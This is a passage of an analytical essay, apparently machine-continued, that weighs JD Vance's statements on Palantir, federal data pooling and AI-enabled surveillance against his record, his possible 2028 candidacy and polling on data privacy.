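When the comedian Theo Von raised Palantir in an interview in the summer of 2025, Vance defended the company, saying it was "just connecting information" between agencies, Parameter reported. Von was unconvinced and told him the country was heading towards a surveillance state, according to Media Matters.

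Vance's answer to Von contains the second reply, that pooling records is not mass surveillance, which is true in some cases. If ICE already has a deportation order for a man and looks up his address, the search is targeted, even if the file holds many other people's addresses. Joe Lonsdale, another of Palantir's founders, claims that its software would have made it easy to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is speculation, but the official inquiry did find that agencies had failed to share what they knew about two of the hijackers. Sharing that information would also have been targeted, because it concerned named suspects.

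The Texas voter check is different because the state ran 18 million people through a federal database, and almost none of them were suspected of anything. It fits the definition of mass surveillance, although many people would accept it as a routine check on eligibility. A search for every phone near a courthouse also fits. Connecting information makes such searches possible, and the word "just" leaves that out.

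Vance could make a stronger version of this reply, but he has not. Much of the federal programme does not need advanced AI. Matching two lists by Social Security number is a technique from the 1970s, and a judge can order an agency to stop. If Vance fears what a language model could infer from everybody's messages, he can support the matching without contradicting himself. This distinction is harder to maintain for face recognition, and it will weaken as agencies apply newer models to the records they have combined.

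The third reply is that a fear can be sincere and still have no effect. Vice presidents usually argue with the president in private, so the lack of public objections does not show that Vance never objected. He may also believe that surveillance is acceptable for finding people who broke immigration law but frightening when it is used on ordinary customers. Or he may worry more about private companies, the only watchers he named on Fox News. That position would be coherent and would explain why the villain in the beer example runs a technology company. It would also be convenient for someone in government, and it would leave out how often the government buys its data from such companies.

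Karp seems to reason the same way. In March 2026 he said there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use AI products for domestic surveillance (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*). In November he warned that a wealth tax would bring mass surveillance, because "AI could impute every single thing you own" (Landymore, 2026, *Palantir CEO, With a Straight Face, Warns That Wealth Tax Will Cause*). He is right that AI could value a stranger's furniture from scattered data, but an immigration agency could use the same ability.

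The public record supports the charge against Vance's conduct much better than the charge that he is insincere. He voted for the money, played down the pooling and named no limit, but nobody outside his circle can know what he fears.

### The 2028 election and the polls

Some commentators think Vance is preparing to run for president. Axios' *Vance enters the media lion's den* (2026) described his summer interviews, including nearly three hours with Rogan in July, as groundwork for an expected campaign in 2028. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026), in the left-leaning magazine Salon, called his scepticism about AI an act. On the right, Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* had already claimed that Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen held "identical views on AI" and that Vance hid them better.

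The timing gives this reading some support, since NBC News Clone noted that Vance grew more sceptical in public as polls found voters worried about AI. But he had objected to government spying in 2024, when it was not a major campaign issue, and he went back to reassuring people in September. He could have said roughly the same things to Bartlett out of worry or to win votes, so the interview is not enough to establish his motive.

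Polls show a large audience for the warning. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 81 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about how companies use the data they collect about them, and 71 per cent about how the government does. Among people who had heard of AI, 81 per cent expected companies' use of it to lead to personal information being used in ways that people would not be comfortable with. Pew did not ask whether AI surveillance should be legal, and people who say they are "somewhat concerned" may never change their vote over it. The survey also predates most of the programmes described above.

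Between 2019 and 2023 the share of Republicans who were worried about the government's use of data rose from 63 to 77 per cent, while the share of Democrats stayed at about 65 per cent. Trump was president during the first survey and Joe Biden during the second. Republicans seem to have worried more about government data when the other party controlled it, much as Vance did in 2024. Opposition to number-plate cameras may not depend on which party is in power. Sam Biddle of The Intercept said in September 2026 that people across "the entire political spectrum" hate the ones made by Flock, which local police forces use under mayors of both parties.
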